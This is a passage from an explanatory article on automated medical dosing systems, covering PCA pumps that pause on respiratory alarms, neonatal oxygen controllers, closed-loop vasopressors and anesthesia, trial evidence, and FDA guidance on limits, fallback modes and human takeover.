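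When the pump pauses, it displays a message, and the monitor's alarm continues while the readings remain outside its limits. The pump that Sng and colleagues tested in Singapore has two levels of response. If oxygen saturation or heart rate falls below a safety threshold, the pump pauses and checks again after a set period. If the readings have recovered, it allows doses again, but with a longer lockout. If they have not, it sounds an alarm. If the readings are critically abnormal, it makes an emergency stop, and a nurse or doctor must review the patient and restart it.

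Requiring a person to restart the pump ensures that someone looks at the patient. If the pump restarts automatically, the patient loses less pain relief after a false alarm, but a patient in real trouble may get no attention until the readings worsen.

The choice of monitor matters because many patients receive extra oxygen after surgery, which can hide slowed breathing from an oximeter. *Incidence of postoperative opioid-induced respiratory depression episodes* (Doufas, Laporta and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 202 patients and found that long pauses in breathing, but not episodes of low oxygen saturation, were 2.8 times as frequent while patients were receiving extra oxygen. Staff may have given oxygen to patients who were already breathing poorly, but the overall result was similar among 88 patients who spent part of the time with oxygen and part without.

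In all nine of McCarter and colleagues' cases, the capnograph raised the alarm and the oximeter did not. Seven of the patients had saturation above 92%. But one patient's saturation was 76%, which should have set off the oximeter's alarm, so that alarm may have been faulty or badly set.

### When the monitor or network fails

The Alaris pause does not activate unless staff attach and start a monitor, according to Queen's University's *Alaris PCA Module Pocket Guide*. The patient can still receive opioids without the extra protection. The Singapore pump instead pauses if it receives no reading for 15 seconds. That is safer for breathing, but a sensor that slips off a finger can interrupt pain relief.

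David Arney, Miroslav Pajic, Insup Lee, Oleg Sokolsky, Julian Goldman and colleagues designed a system in which the pump and oximeter are separate devices on a network. A computer called the supervisor reads the oximeter and signals the pump to stop when necessary. King, Arney and colleagues (2010) built a rapid prototype of such a system, and Feng, King and colleagues (2014) set out a structured argument for its safety.

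A stop command is useless if the network loses it. In *Physiological Closed-loop Controllers for MDCPS*, Mangharam and Pappas (2012) describe the group's solution, which is to give the pump permission to run for a limited time. Suppose each permission lasts 30 seconds and the supervisor renews it every 10. One lost message has no effect, but if the network fails completely, the pump stops within 30 seconds. *Dependability enhancing mechanisms for integrated clinical environments* describes a later design in which each device receives a list of commands for the coming rounds. If no new list arrives, the device works through the old one and then enters its fail-safe mode.

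The fallback is simple because stopping the opioid is safer for a patient whose breathing nobody is monitoring. Mangharam and Pappas point out that an automatic insulin system has no such simple fallback.

### Seconds for the pump, minutes for the drug

The group calculated whether the pump would stop in time. Its worst-case delays were:

| Source of delay | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Oximeter | 1.0 |
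| Network | 0.5 |
| Supervisor | 0.2 |
| Pump's response to the command | 0.1 |
| Pump coming to a stop | 2.0 |
| Total | 3.8 |

The total must be no longer than the shortest time in which a patient could go from an alarming saturation to a critical one. The group's simplest model assumes that saturation falls quickly at first and then levels off toward a minimum. If *A* is the alarming level, *K* the critical level, *M* the minimum and *α* the speed of the fall, the available time is

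*t* = (1/*α*) × ln[(*A* − *M*)/(*K* − *M*)].

With invented values of 90% for *A*, 80% for *K*, 70% for *M* and 0.01 per second for *α*, the available time is 100 × ln 2, or about 69 seconds, which is much longer than a delay of 3.8 seconds.

The researchers then used UPPAAL, a program that checks every possible sequence of events in a simplified model. They verified that the pump always stopped once the patient entered the alarming range, and that the patient never reached the critical range.

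A pump on a ward may wait much longer before it stops. In one of McCarter and colleagues' cases, the pump paused only after the patient had breathed fewer than six times a minute for more than one or two minutes. Waiting keeps the pump from pausing over brief sensor errors, but a wait of 70 seconds would exceed the time available in the example.

The drug's delay is a much bigger problem. An earlier version of the slides by Mangharam and Pappas allowed 10 seconds for the drug to affect the patient, for a total of 13.8 seconds. Morphine takes far longer. Suppose its effect builds evenly over 30 minutes, and a patient has been taking 1 mg every 10 minutes. If the pump stops just after a dose, all of that dose's effect is still to come, along with two-thirds of the previous dose's and one-third of the one before that. This adds up to 2 mg, and stopping the pump faster would not reduce it.

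With a 10-minute lockout between doses, a two-minute delay in stopping the pump can allow at most one more dose, so how soon a nurse arrives may matter more than how fast the pump stops. The formal proof is strong evidence about how the pump and network behave, but its conclusion about the patient depends on a model of the body that the researchers wanted to improve.

Nurses found all nine patients in McCarter and colleagues' cases unresponsive. Stopping the drug was not enough for four of them, who needed naloxone. One 64-year-old woman recovered after staff simply stopped the drug, and her breathing rate soon returned to 14 a minute.

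### How often breathing slows

Khanna and colleagues' PRODIGY study monitored 1,335 patients on opioids for a median of 24 hours. Staff could not see the readings, so the study shows what happens when nobody responds to the monitor. At least one episode occurred in 614 patients (46%), with an episode defined as more than 30 seconds without breathing or at least three minutes of an abnormal reading, such as 5 or fewer breaths per minute or oxygen saturation of 85% or less. Medtronic, which makes the monitors, funded the study, and Overdyk chaired it.

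Reported rates of respiratory depression depend heavily on how it is defined. *Nocturnal respiratory abnormalities among ward-level postoperative patients* compares an earlier study, in which 41% of patients breathed fewer than 10 times a minute, with one by McCarter and colleagues, in which 1.4% breathed fewer than 6 times a minute. Most of the PRODIGY episodes were long pauses in breathing rather than a persistently slow rate. Of the 1,495 people enrolled, 596 had a confirmed pause and 155 a confirmed slow rate. A pump set to stop at 5 breaths a minute might therefore have stopped for about one patient in ten, while one that responded to every long pause in breathing would have stopped for about four in ten.

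Few of these episodes led to obvious harm. Monitoring detected only ten opioid-related adverse events. But patients with an episode were about two and a half times as likely as others to have an adverse event that required a rescue, such as a call to the emergency team.

### Before and after the pause

St. Joseph's/Candler, a health system in Georgia, had three serious PCA events in the two years before it adopted pumps with built-in capnography. It then reported none, according to Physician-Patient Alliance for Health & Safety's *Case Study in How to Eliminate Adverse Events, Improve Patient Safety* (2012). Staff had found it hard to predict which patients were at high risk, so they required a capnograph with every PCA pump (APSF Newsletter, 2012). The drop is encouraging, but hospitals often make changes after an unusually bad period, and the next period would probably have been better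 even without the new pumps.

At a medical center in the Midwest, severe reactions fell 79%, from 3.08 to 0.64 per 10,000 patients given opioids, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Successfully Reducing Opioid-Related Adverse Events* (2020). Reports of mild and moderate reactions rose, perhaps because monitors caught problems earlier. But the hospital also trained staff, screened for sleep apnea and rewrote its PCA orders, and average opioid treatment became a third shorter, falling from 2.05 to 1.37 days. If risk were proportional to time on opioids, the shorter treatment alone would have lowered the severe reaction rate to about 2.06. The remaining drop to 0.64 is large, but it can't be attributed to the automatic pause alone because the hospital made other changes too.

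McCarter and colleagues followed 634 patients after three hospitals installed the Alaris system. All nine patients with dangerously slow breathing recovered, and the researchers concluded that monitoring and automatic pausing had improved outcomes in situations that could have been fatal. The study had no comparison group. In every case the alarm also brought a nurse, who might have saved the patient even if the pump had kept running.

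None of these studies randomly assigned patients to the same pump and monitor with the pause on or off, as PROLOG did with the automatic stop on an insulin pump. They provide much stronger evidence for monitoring patients on opioids than for the pause itself.

### False pauses and pain

The main objection to an automatic pause is that false alarms will leave patients in pain. In PRODIGY, monitors flagged possible episodes in 1,347 patients, and expert reviewers confirmed at least one episode in 655 of them. About half of the flagged patients had no confirmed episode. These figures don't give the share of alarms that were false, because the reviewers stopped checking a patient's episodes once they had confirmed one.

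In the Singapore study, the pump paused for 14 of 19 women and made an emergency stop for 10. Some pauses followed a heart rate below 60 while oxygen saturation was above 95%, which is weak evidence of an opioid overdose. The investigators acknowledged that faulty readings could cause false alerts. Yet after 24 hours the median pain score was 0 out of 10 at rest and 3 when moving, and all the women were satisfied. None had a clinically significant breathing problem. Because there was no control group, the study cannot show whether the women would have had less pain without the pauses.

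One reply is that a short pause does little harm compared with a brain injury. PRODIGY allows a rough estimate of how much larger *H* must be than *C* to justify pausing. There were ten adverse events among 655 patients with confirmed episodes, or about one per 65 patients, so if each patient had one pause, *H* would have to be about 65 times *C*. Many patients had several episodes, and with six pauses each, the ratio would have to be nearly 400. That seems reasonable if a pause lasts a few minutes, but less so if the patient has to wait in severe pain for a busy nurse. The required ratio is also higher than these figures, because stopping the pump would not have prevented every event.

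Monitoring can also improve pain relief, because fear of slowed breathing leads clinicians to give too little opioid. McCarter and colleagues report that capnography made staff more confident about continuing opioids. But a pump that pauses too often could make pain relief worse. Overdyk describes a patient whose nurses, frustrated by her poor pain control, injected extra hydromorphone outside the pump's limits. She stopped breathing and suffered a brain injury. A nurse might respond to a false pause in the same way, and the pump would not count that dose.

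Frequent false pauses could also lead staff to switch the feature off or stop paying attention, much as people who supervise AI agents may begin to approve requests without reading them. Requiring two signs before pausing would reduce false pauses. In PRODIGY, low oxygen saturation combined with low exhaled carbon dioxide was the most specific sign of a real episode, with a specificity of almost 99%. But a pump that waited for both would miss many patients whose breathing had slowed while extra oxygen kept their saturation normal.

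## Treatments where too much and too little both do harm

Stopping an opioid is almost always safer for a patient whose breathing has slowed, so a pump that loses its monitor's signal can stop. Some treatments, such as oxygen for premature babies, drugs that raise blood pressure and general anesthesia, have no such safe default. Too much or too little can injure the patient, and the safer direction can reverse within minutes. Designers of automatic systems for these treatments let the machine both raise and lower the dose, but give it a target range and limit how far and how fast it can change the dose.

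### Oxygen for premature babies

Babies born before 28 weeks of pregnancy have immature lungs and often stop breathing for short spells, and most need extra oxygen. Too little oxygen can injure the brain and bowel or kill the baby. Too much oxygen damages the lungs and contributes to retinopathy of prematurity, an abnormal growth of blood vessels in the eye that can cause blindness.

A project called NeOProM measured this trade-off by combining five large trials with 4,965 babies. The trials randomly assigned each baby to a lower target for oxygen saturation (85–89%) or a higher one (91–95%). Almudares, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Oxygen Saturation Targeting in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, report the results:

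| Outcome | Lower target | Higher target | Effect of the lower target per 1,000 babies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death by 18 to 24 months | 19.9% | 17.1% | 28 more |
| Severe necrotizing enterocolitis (a bowel disease) | 9.2% | 6.9% | 23 more |
| Treatment for retinopathy | 10.9% | 14.9% | 40 fewer |

Most people would accept 40 more eye treatments to avoid 28 deaths, and guidelines now favor the higher end. The American Academy of Pediatrics suggests 90–95%, and European guidelines recommend 90–94%. But the table does not support raising oxygen without limit. In an earlier trial, older premature babies with a target of 96–99% had worse lung outcomes than those with a target of 89–94%, and their eyes did no better.

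A machine allowed to adjust oxygen in only one direction would fail these babies, whichever direction that was. If it could only lower oxygen, it could do nothing when a baby stopped breathing. Nair, Loganathan and colleagues (2022) report in *Automated Oxygen Delivery in Neonatal Intensive Care* that, in one large trial, babies whose saturation stayed below 80% for at least a minute had a 66% higher risk of late death or major disability. Sicker babies have more of these spells, so low oxygen may not explain the whole difference. A machine that could only raise oxygen would treat the spell but leave the setting too high once the baby was breathing again. Nair and colleagues attribute most high readings in babies on extra oxygen to this kind of overshoot.

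The inequality in the first section leads to the same conclusion. A 5% suspicion could justify stopping insulin there because stopping needlessly did little harm. If the two possible errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50% in both directions, and neither direction is a safer default.

### How a machine holds a band

A pulse oximeter on the baby's hand or foot measures saturation, and the controller changes the share of oxygen in the gas the baby breathes, from 21% (ordinary air) up to 100%. Some controllers follow a list of rules, and some use a model of the baby's physiology. Others use a standard engineering method called proportional-integral-derivative control, which calculates the dose from three terms:

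dose = *K*₁*e* + *K*₂ × (sum of *e* over time) + *K*₃ × (rate of change of *e*).

Here *e* is the gap between the target and the measurement, and the designer chooses the three constants. The first term responds to the present gap, the second to a gap that persists, and the third to how quickly the gap is changing. The formula is symmetric, so a reading three points too high produces a correction of the same size as one three points too low, but with the opposite sign.

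Designers can still favor one direction by letting the machine move faster that way. Hamilton Medical's *O2 assist working principles* gives the rules for an oxygen controller built into the company's ventilators. Each change is a percentage of the current setting:

| Saturation reading | Change in oxygen | Time between changes |
|---|---|---|
| Below the emergency lower limit | Up 50% | 30 seconds |
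| Below the target band | Up 10% | 30 seconds |
| Within the band | Fine adjustment toward the middle | Not stated |
| Above the target band | Down 4% | 60 seconds |
| Above the emergency upper limit | Down 10% | 60 seconds |

Suppose a patient is on 30% oxygen and their reading drops below the emergency lower limit. The machine raises the setting in three steps, to 45%, 67.5% and then the maximum of 100%, within 90 seconds. If the reading then settles just above the band, the machine takes about half an hour to return to 30%. Even if the reading is above the emergency upper limit, the return takes 12 minutes. These rules suit a patient for whom a few minutes of low oxygen are much worse than half an hour of excess, but for a premature baby the slow descent prolongs the exposure to too much oxygen.

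SPOC, an oxygen controller for newborns, deals with this differently. After a spell of low blood oxygen, it lowers the oxygen setting quickly until it is near the baby's usual level, or baseline, and more slowly below that. *Pulse oximetry signal loss during hypoxic episodes in preterm infants* describes a study of 24 babies in which SPOC was also capped at 15 percentage points above baseline. A baby who normally needed 30% oxygen could therefore receive no more than 45% without a person's help.

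The fallback mode also has to avoid both extremes. When SPOC loses the oximeter signal, it switches to a preset backup value, which in that study was the baseline. The baseline is probably close to what a stable baby needs, but may be too little if the signal drops out while the baby is not breathing.

Clinicians still make the most important decision, where to set the target band. A baby with high pressure in the arteries of the lungs may need a higher target, and one with severe retinopathy may need a lower one. Instead of confirming each increase in dose, as they would under a one-directional limit, clinicians choose the target and let the machine make the changes. This gives the machine much more authority, because a badly chosen target affects every adjustment it makes. SLE, a ventilator manufacturer, says that its OxyGenie controller can adjust oxygen every second, which is too often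 for anyone to confirm each change.

### Time in the band

Nurses adjusting oxygen by hand find it hard to keep a baby within the intended range. In one study of several hospitals, babies spent between 16% and 64% of the time in that range, depending on the hospital.

Automatic control improves on this. Cochrane's *Automated oxygen delivery for preterm infants with breathing difficulties*, a 2023 review, covers 18 randomized trials with 457 babies, most lasting less than a day. Compared with routine manual control, automation increased the time babies spent in the band by 13.5 percentage points, or a little over three hours a day. Compared with manual control by extra staff, the advantage was only about 7 points and could have been due to chance. That comparison included just 19 babies, but it suggests that some of automation's benefit comes from more frequent attention.

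Time in the band can also hide which side a machine errs on. Salverda and colleagues gave 15 babies a day on OxyGenie and a day on an older controller, CLiO2, in random order. Nair and colleagues report the median shares of time:

| | OxyGenie | CLiO2 |
|---|---|---|
| In the band | 80.2% | 68.5% |
| Above the band | 6.3% | 15.9% |
| Below the band | 14.7% | 9.3% |

OxyGenie seems clearly better at keeping babies within the target oxygen range, but the babies spent more time with low oxygen, the side that NeOProM linked to more deaths. The depth and length of each drop would matter more than the total time below the range. A trial of a two-sided controller therefore needs to report results above and below the range separately.

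### The trial that measured harm to babies

By 2019, hospitals in Europe could buy ventilators with automatic oxygen control for newborns, but no large trial had shown that babies did better with it. *Automatic versus manual control of oxygen and neonatal clinical outcomes* (Franz, Maiwald and colleagues, 2026) reports the FiO₂-C trial, which tested this with 1,082 babies born at 23 to 27 weeks, in 32 intensive care units in China, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK. Half received automatic control in addition to manual adjustment, and half received manual adjustment alone, often for weeks.

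| Outcome | Automatic control | Manual control |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four below (main measure) | 39% | 41% |
| Death | 9% | 9% |
| Necrotizing enterocolitis | 5% | 7% |
| Chronic lung disease | 21% | 23% |
| Severe retinopathy | 18% | 19% |

Every difference favors automation or is zero, but all are small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.47 for the main measure). Serious adverse events were about equally common, at 197 with automation and 192 without. Hospitals reported four serious software incidents, but apparently none harmed a baby. Franz and colleagues concluded that automation did not improve clinical outcomes, but that hospitals might consider it safe for long-term use to reduce nurses' workload.

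The trial stopped early because it recruited too few babies, so it cannot rule out a benefit from automation. *Effects of closed-loop automatic control of the inspiratory fraction of oxygen (FiO2-C)* (Maiwald, Niemarkt and colleagues, 2019) describes the plan to enroll 2,340 babies and look for a fall in the main measure from 50% to 44%. The final result is compatible with anything from about 10 fewer affected babies per 100 to 5 more, a range that includes the hoped-for reduction of 6.

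That hope may have been too high in any case. Maiwald and colleagues assumed that swings in oxygen cause 25–50% of these complications and that automation removes 25–50% of the swings. If both figures are 25%, automation prevents only about 6% of complications. The trial found a difference close to that, which would take roughly 8,000 babies to confirm. Staff in both groups had also been trained in careful manual control, which made it harder for automation to show a benefit.

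LMU Klinikum, one of the participating hospitals, drew a more optimistic conclusion. Its *Automated ventilation systems in neonatology* (2026) reports that hospitals in the trial used three kinds of ventilator, and that the kind on its own wards reduced dangerous lung complications by 35%. This effect may be real, since algorithms do differ, as the comparison of OxyGenie and CLiO2 shows. But testing three ventilators separately at the usual 5% significance level carries about a 14% chance of at least one false positive. The finding is therefore a weak reason to choose that algorithm now, though it is a good reason to test it in a new trial.

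### When a normal reading hides a problem

A controller that keeps saturation normal can hide the fact that a baby is getting sicker. If a baby develops an infection and needs more and more oxygen, the controller supplies it and the saturation alarm stays silent. To catch this, Nair and colleagues' unit tracks the baseline oxygen setting and alerts medical staff when it rises by more than 5%. The cap on SPOC could serve a similar purpose, because if a baby needs more oxygen than the cap allows, saturation will drift out of the band and set off an alarm.

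Extra oxygen may also be the wrong treatment, because a baby who has stopped breathing may need someone to stimulate them or push air into their lungs.

As with insulin pumps, a sensor error is more dangerous when the machine is allowed to raise the dose as well as lower it. In a survey of 192 UK neonatal units, 19 used automatic oxygen control. Most of those reported no adverse outcomes, but there were two reports of a displaced probe causing the machine to give too much oxygen.

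### Drugs that raise blood pressure

Blood pressure often falls during surgery and in intensive care, and clinicians raise it with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. The most common is norepinephrine, which they infuse continuously into a vein. Low pressure can damage the kidneys and heart, while high pressure makes the heart work harder and increases the risk of bleeding.

An automatic system measures arterial pressure continuously and adjusts the infusion to keep the average, mean arterial pressure, near a target. It must be able to raise the dose, because a patient whose pressure is falling may not be able to wait for a nurse, and to lower it, because surgery and recovery change how much the patient needs. Stopping the infusion is not a safe fallback, because the pressure of a patient who depends on the drug could collapse.

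Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings*, combined six randomized trials that compared such systems with manual adjustment in 215 adults:

| Setting and year | Patients | Pressure goal or main measure | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| After major abdominal surgery (2024) | 53 | 80–90 mmHg | 2 hours |
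| Severe brain injury (2024) | 18 | Within 5 mmHg of the chosen goal | 4 hours |
| After heart surgery (2022) | 37 | 65–75 mmHg | 2 hours |
| Abdominal or orthopedic surgery, with automated help on fluids (2021) | 38 | Time below 90% of usual pressure | The operation |
| Abdominal surgery (2021) | 30 | Time below 90% of usual pressure | The operation |
| Septic shock, while withdrawing the drug (2008) | 39 | Time until the patient no longer needed the drug | Until withdrawal or death |

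Automation increased the time patients' blood pressure was in the target range by about 34 percentage points and cut the time it was low by 18 points. After heart surgery, for example, patients had low pressure 1.4% of the time with automation and 12.5% without it, according to the review *Closed-Loop Pharmacologic Control of Blood Pressure*. Time with high pressure fell by 10 points, but that could have been chance.

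These are large improvements in blood pressure, but there is no evidence yet that patients recover better. Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues found no significant difference in complications or time in intensive care. Only three trials reported major complications, and their combined result is compatible with anything from an 85% lower risk to more than triple the risk. A few hours may also be too short for better blood pressure to change a patient's recovery, and the FiO₂-C trial shows that even weeks of automatic control may have an effect too small to detect.

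*Evaluation of Automated Vasopressor Administration Algorithms Using Lower-Limit Control for Intraoperative Hypotension*, a 2025 simulation study, explains that most automated designs steer toward a target pressure, while anesthesiologists often follow a simpler rule and give a vasopressor only when pressure falls below a set limit. A machine that followed the clinicians' rule would act in only one direction, adding the drug when pressure was low and then waiting for the dose to wear off. An insulin pump with threshold suspend acts in the opposite direction, by stopping the drug. The clinicians' rule depends on small doses of a drug that wears off within minutes, and it would be reckless with insulin, which acts much more slowly.

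Correcting low blood pressure can also hide the underlying problem, as giving oxygen can. If a patient is bleeding, a vasopressor may keep the reading normal for a while without replacing any blood. Because low pressure has several possible causes, SEDASYS alerted the clinician when pressure fell but did not stop the propofol.

### Automatic anesthesia

A patient under general anesthesia may become aware of the operation if the dose is too small. If the dose is too large, blood pressure can fall and the patient takes longer to wake up. SEDASYS could avoid the problem of awareness because its patients were supposed to stay responsive, and a lighter dose meant discomfort at worst. But a patient paralyzed for surgery cannot squeeze a handset or say that the drug is wearing off.

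Automatic systems for propofol therefore measure the brain's electrical activity with sensors on the forehead. A monitor turns the signal into a number, such as the bispectral index, which runs from 0 (no detectable activity) to 100 (fully awake). The usual target range for surgery is 40 to 60. The controller raises the infusion rate when the index is too high and lowers it when the index is too low, usually between a minimum and maximum dose.

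The index is an indirect measure, and a controller that follows it can miss other harm. Muscle activity can raise the index in a deeply anesthetized patient, and the machine could respond by adding propofol. The patient's blood pressure may also fall while the index stays in its band. FDA advises manufacturers to consider the drug's other effects, including lower blood pressure from anesthetics, and any other closed-loop device treating the same patient. If one machine gives more propofol and another responds with more norepinephrine, both readings may stay on target while the doses of both drugs climb. A cap on each dose would eventually expose the problem.

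Machines that control anesthetic gas have an easier task. The anesthesiologist sets a target for the gas concentration at the end of each exhaled breath, which approximates the concentration in the blood, and the machine adjusts the supply to reach that target. The machine measures the drug rather than its effect on the brain, so a person still decides how deep the anesthesia should be.

### Approval in Europe and the United States

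Automatic control of anesthetic gas is available in the United States and Europe. The FDA approved GE HealthCare's End-tidal Control software in 2022, years after European hospitals began using machines of this kind.

Automatic oxygen for newborns is much better established in Europe. When the FiO₂-C trial's protocol appeared in 2019, its ventilators already had the CE mark, which a device needs for sale in the European Union. Vapotherm, an American company, received the mark for its Oxygen Assist Module in March 2020 (Business Wire, 2020). These products reached hospitals on evidence about time in the target oxygen band, years before the FiO₂-C results on deaths and complications.

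Vapotherm had less success in its home country, the US, where it stopped a trial of the module in premature babies. There was "no path to obtain FDA approval" for that older model, according to the registry entry for *Maintaining Optimal HVNI Delivery Using Automatic Titration of Oxygen in Preterm Infants*. This explanation covers only one product and does not mean that the FDA has rejected automatic oxygen control in general.

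FDA's 2023 guidance names automatic oxygen, blood pressure control and anesthesia guided by brain activity as examples of closed-loop technology, but this does not amount to approval of any product. The six randomized trials of automatic vasopressor control would give a regulator little evidence about rare harms, because only 106 of their patients received automatic control, most for a few hours or the length of an operation.

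## What regulators ask of a device that doses by itself

FDA's general guidance on closed-loop devices, issued in September 2023, covers insulin pumps, oxygen controllers, blood pressure systems and anesthesia machines. It recommends both minimum and maximum limits on what a machine may deliver, rather than a limit in only one direction. Much of its other advice concerns what happens when automatic control ends and a person has to take over.

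FDA's guidance on these devices is not binding. When it says a company "should" do something, that is a recommendation, and the company may take another approach that satisfies the law. But FDA has written binding rules for one group of these devices, automated insulin controllers.

### From workshop to guidance

The guidance grew out of a public workshop on closed-loop devices for critical care, which FDA held in October 2015, and it draws on participants' feedback. Parvinian and colleagues published a summary of the discussion topics in 2018. Experts told the agency that overseeing these devices requires regulators who thoroughly understand algorithms, according to The Gray Sheet's *To Best Oversee Physiological Closed-Loop Devices, FDA Needs Regulators Who ‘Get’ Algorithms*.

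FDA published a draft of the guidance in December 2021 and invited comments. *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback* (Al-Faruque, 2023) reports that BD wanted the examples to include systems that warm or cool patients. GE wanted a warning about sensors whose calibration drifts over time, and Medtronic wanted one about sensor failure. FDA made all three changes, none of which concerned whether a device may raise a dose as well as lower it.

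### Limits on what the machine delivers

The FDA suggests upper and lower limits on delivery and a limit on the total. It also suggests limiting how quickly delivery may change and how far the patient's reading may overshoot or undershoot the target. Without these last two limits, a controller giving a slow-acting drug may add too much and then cut the dose too sharply, making the reading swing above and below the target.

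How often a machine adjusts the dose can matter as much as the size of each step. FDA's example is a controller that follows a table of doses from a clinical study. In the study, staff changed the infusion once an hour, but the machine might apply the same table more often. If the drug takes 30 minutes to act and the machine can raise the dose every five minutes, it could make six increases before the first takes full effect. The study would then be weak evidence that the machine is safe.

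FDA also expects a machine to deliver a drug consistently with its label, including any maximum rate or total. Some labels allow for judgment. Propofol's, for example, lets clinicians exceed the intensive-care maximum if the benefits outweigh the risks. A machine that measures only one or two signs can't judge well when that exception applies, so a designer could prevent it from exceeding the maximum without confirmation.

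### Entering and leaving automatic control

Before automatic control begins, the device needs enough information about the patient to dose safely. FDA calls this information the entrance criteria. The exit criteria are the information the device gives the user when automatic control ends, so that the user can manage the patient safely.

The FDA illustrates a fallback mode, which takes over after a fault, with a drug-delivery device whose sensor becomes disconnected. The device alerts the user and continues to deliver the drug at a preset level.

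Continuing the infusion suits a patient who depends on norepinephrine, but not one on opioids whose breathing nobody is monitoring. FDA gives the preset dose only as an example of a fallback, so each manufacturer has to choose one that fits the drug and the patient.

After 20 minutes without sensor data, the Omnipod 5 insulin pump delivers no more than the preprogrammed background insulin, according to Innolitics. Treatment therefore continues, but the pump loses its authority to add extra insulin.

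FDA says that for the user to take over, the device should show how much drug it has delivered automatically, the history of the patient's vital signs, why the mode changed and how to fix the problem. When automatic control resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter any treatment they gave in the meantime. Suppose a pump may deliver at most 10 mg in an hour. It delivers 6 mg and loses its sensor, and a nurse then gives 3 mg by hand. If the pump resumes within the hour and nobody enters the nurse's dose, it will allow another 4 mg, for a total of 13 mg.

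FDA also recommends that the device log mode changes, automatic adjustments, clinicians' interventions and everything users enter. If a patient is harmed, investigators can use the log to work out whether the cause was a faulty reading, the algorithm or a person's decision.

### Testing whether people can take over

A fallback that relies on a person works only if that person notices the problem, understands it and acts before the patient is harmed. FDA advises designers to consider the user's reaction time, training and access to the controls. If a company's instructions rely on the user to recognize danger and step in, FDA asks for test results showing that this is an adequate safeguard. Those results are in effect evidence about *r*, the probability from the first section that someone answers in time.

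Such tests can make users look more reliable than they are, because participants know that someone is watching and may expect a fault. The FDA acknowledges that errors caused by automation are hard to predict and that some tests may have to take place during real use. It recommends that clinical trials record how users respond when faults occur and the device enters fallback mode. But a trial may include few faults. If a fault occurs on average once in 1,000 hours, a trial of 100 patients for ten hours each would produce about one fault.

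One of the two studies that FDA required for SEDASYS would have collected this kind of evidence, but it ended early.

Engineers can use simulation to produce faults on demand. In one method, they connect the real device to a computer model of a patient, and users can also practice on this setup. FDA expects the test model to differ from the one used to design the controller, since otherwise the test could repeat the designers' mistaken assumptions. The test model may also need to include more of the body's responses. *A Lumped-Parameter Model of the Cardiovascular System Response*, which presents a model for testing machines that give fluids automatically, argues that animal and clinical studies alone may cover too few situations.

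### How automation affects its users

FDA identifies four hazards that arise from the way people work with automation:

| Hazard | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Believing what an automated system reports without checking it | A wearer skips insulin because the sensor reads falsely low |
| Complacency | Monitoring the device less often or less carefully because errors seem unlikely | A nurse looks in less often on a patient with an automatic pump |
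| Loss of situational awareness | Knowing less about the patient or device because the device makes and carries out the decisions | A doctor who answers an alarm does not know how much drug the patient has received |
| Skill degradation | Losing the ability to decide and act through lack of practice | After years with a fully closed loop, a wearer cannot calculate a meal dose |

A more reliable device can make these hazards worse because its users become less alert to failures and get less practice handling them. If a device fails once in five years, many users will face their first failure unprepared. FDA therefore suggests training in which users experience automation failures, missed alarms and their own complacency before they face these problems with a patient.

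A one-directional limit keeps people involved in every increase, which may preserve some skill and awareness, but it also depends on their judgment. If a clinician trusts the machine too much and confirms an increase without examining the patient, the confirmation adds little protection.

### When a correction hides a patient's decline

Devices that automatically give oxygen or vasopressors can keep a reading normal while the patient gets worse, a danger FDA warns of in closed-loop devices generally. Suppose a patient is bleeding slowly after surgery while a machine holds blood pressure at 75 mmHg. Over an hour, the machine raises norepinephrine from 4 to 8 and then to 16 micrograms a minute, and an alarm set for 65 mmHg stays silent. Without the machine, the pressure would have fallen and set off the alarm, or a nurse would have noticed that the patient kept needing more of the drug.

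To address this, FDA recommends that the device display how much it is delivering now and how much it delivered earlier, with alarms where necessary. In this example, an alarm that sounded whenever the dose doubled would have brought someone when the dose reached 8 micrograms. FDA also recommends alerting the user if delivery stays at its maximum for longer than expected without bringing the patient to the target.

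Requiring a person to confirm each increase would make a rising dose harder to miss. But a machine that can only reduce a dose can also hide a problem. If an insulin pump's programmed background rate is too high, the pump may keep glucose near normal by stopping delivery several times every night. The wearer may not realize the rate needs changing unless the pump reports how often it stops.

### Machine learning and the international standard

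FDA's guidance is not meant to give specific recommendations for controllers that use machine learning, in which software develops its rules from data. FDA advises companies to discuss their design and test plans for these controllers with the agency. It also asks them to describe the model, how they trained it, how they divided the data between training and testing, and how the patients in the data represent those who will use the device.

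This information helps reviewers judge whether the algorithm was trained on data from suitable patients, but it does not guarantee a safe dose in an unfamiliar situation. A fixed cap can still limit the dose in that situation, whatever the algorithm calculates. The FDA also mentions supervisory layers, which determine when the system switches from automatic control to a manual or preset mode.

FDA recommends that companies follow IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for closed-loop controllers in medical equipment, during development. The standard, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers adaptive controllers and neural networks as well as simpler types (IEC, 2007). It addresses how a company analyzes, designs and tests a controller, and includes sections on alarms, usability and logging. FDA also refers companies to it for performance measures, such as how quickly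 a reading settles and how far it remains from the target. A 2020 amendment updated the standard's links to other standards on risk management and usability (IEC, 2020).

The legal basis for FDA's advice on design changed on February 2, 2026, when revised quality-management rules took effect. The rules incorporate the international standard ISO 13485, which FDA considers substantially similar to the old requirements. They apply to medical devices in general, so companies with adaptive dosing algorithms must follow them, but they don't add a safety test specifically for those algorithms.

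### Binding rules for insulin controllers

US law automatically places a new type of medical device in class III, the highest-risk class, unless FDA reclassifies it. In 2019, Tandem asked FDA to put Control-IQ in class II. FDA agreed in December and set special controls, which are binding requirements for that type of device. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) added them to federal regulations as 21 CFR 862.1356. "Interoperable" means the controller can work with separate sensors and pumps.

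| Subject | What the manufacturer must provide |
|---|---|
| Performance | Clinical data from the intended users in realistic situations |
| Rare harms | Data collected after sale, if FDA considers this necessary |
| Users | A study showing that they can operate the device safely, and a training plan |
| Lost connections | Tests showing that treatment stays safe during and after an interruption |
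| Records | A log of commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections |
| Children | A label warning against use except where evidence shows it is safe |

The rule requires these controllers to follow several of the guidance's recommendations, including logging and tests with users. It sets no maximum dose and does not limit whether a controller may increase or decrease the dose. FDA lists "inappropriate drug delivery" as a risk, which covers too little insulin as well as too much. The label must report both severe low glucose and ketoacidosis.

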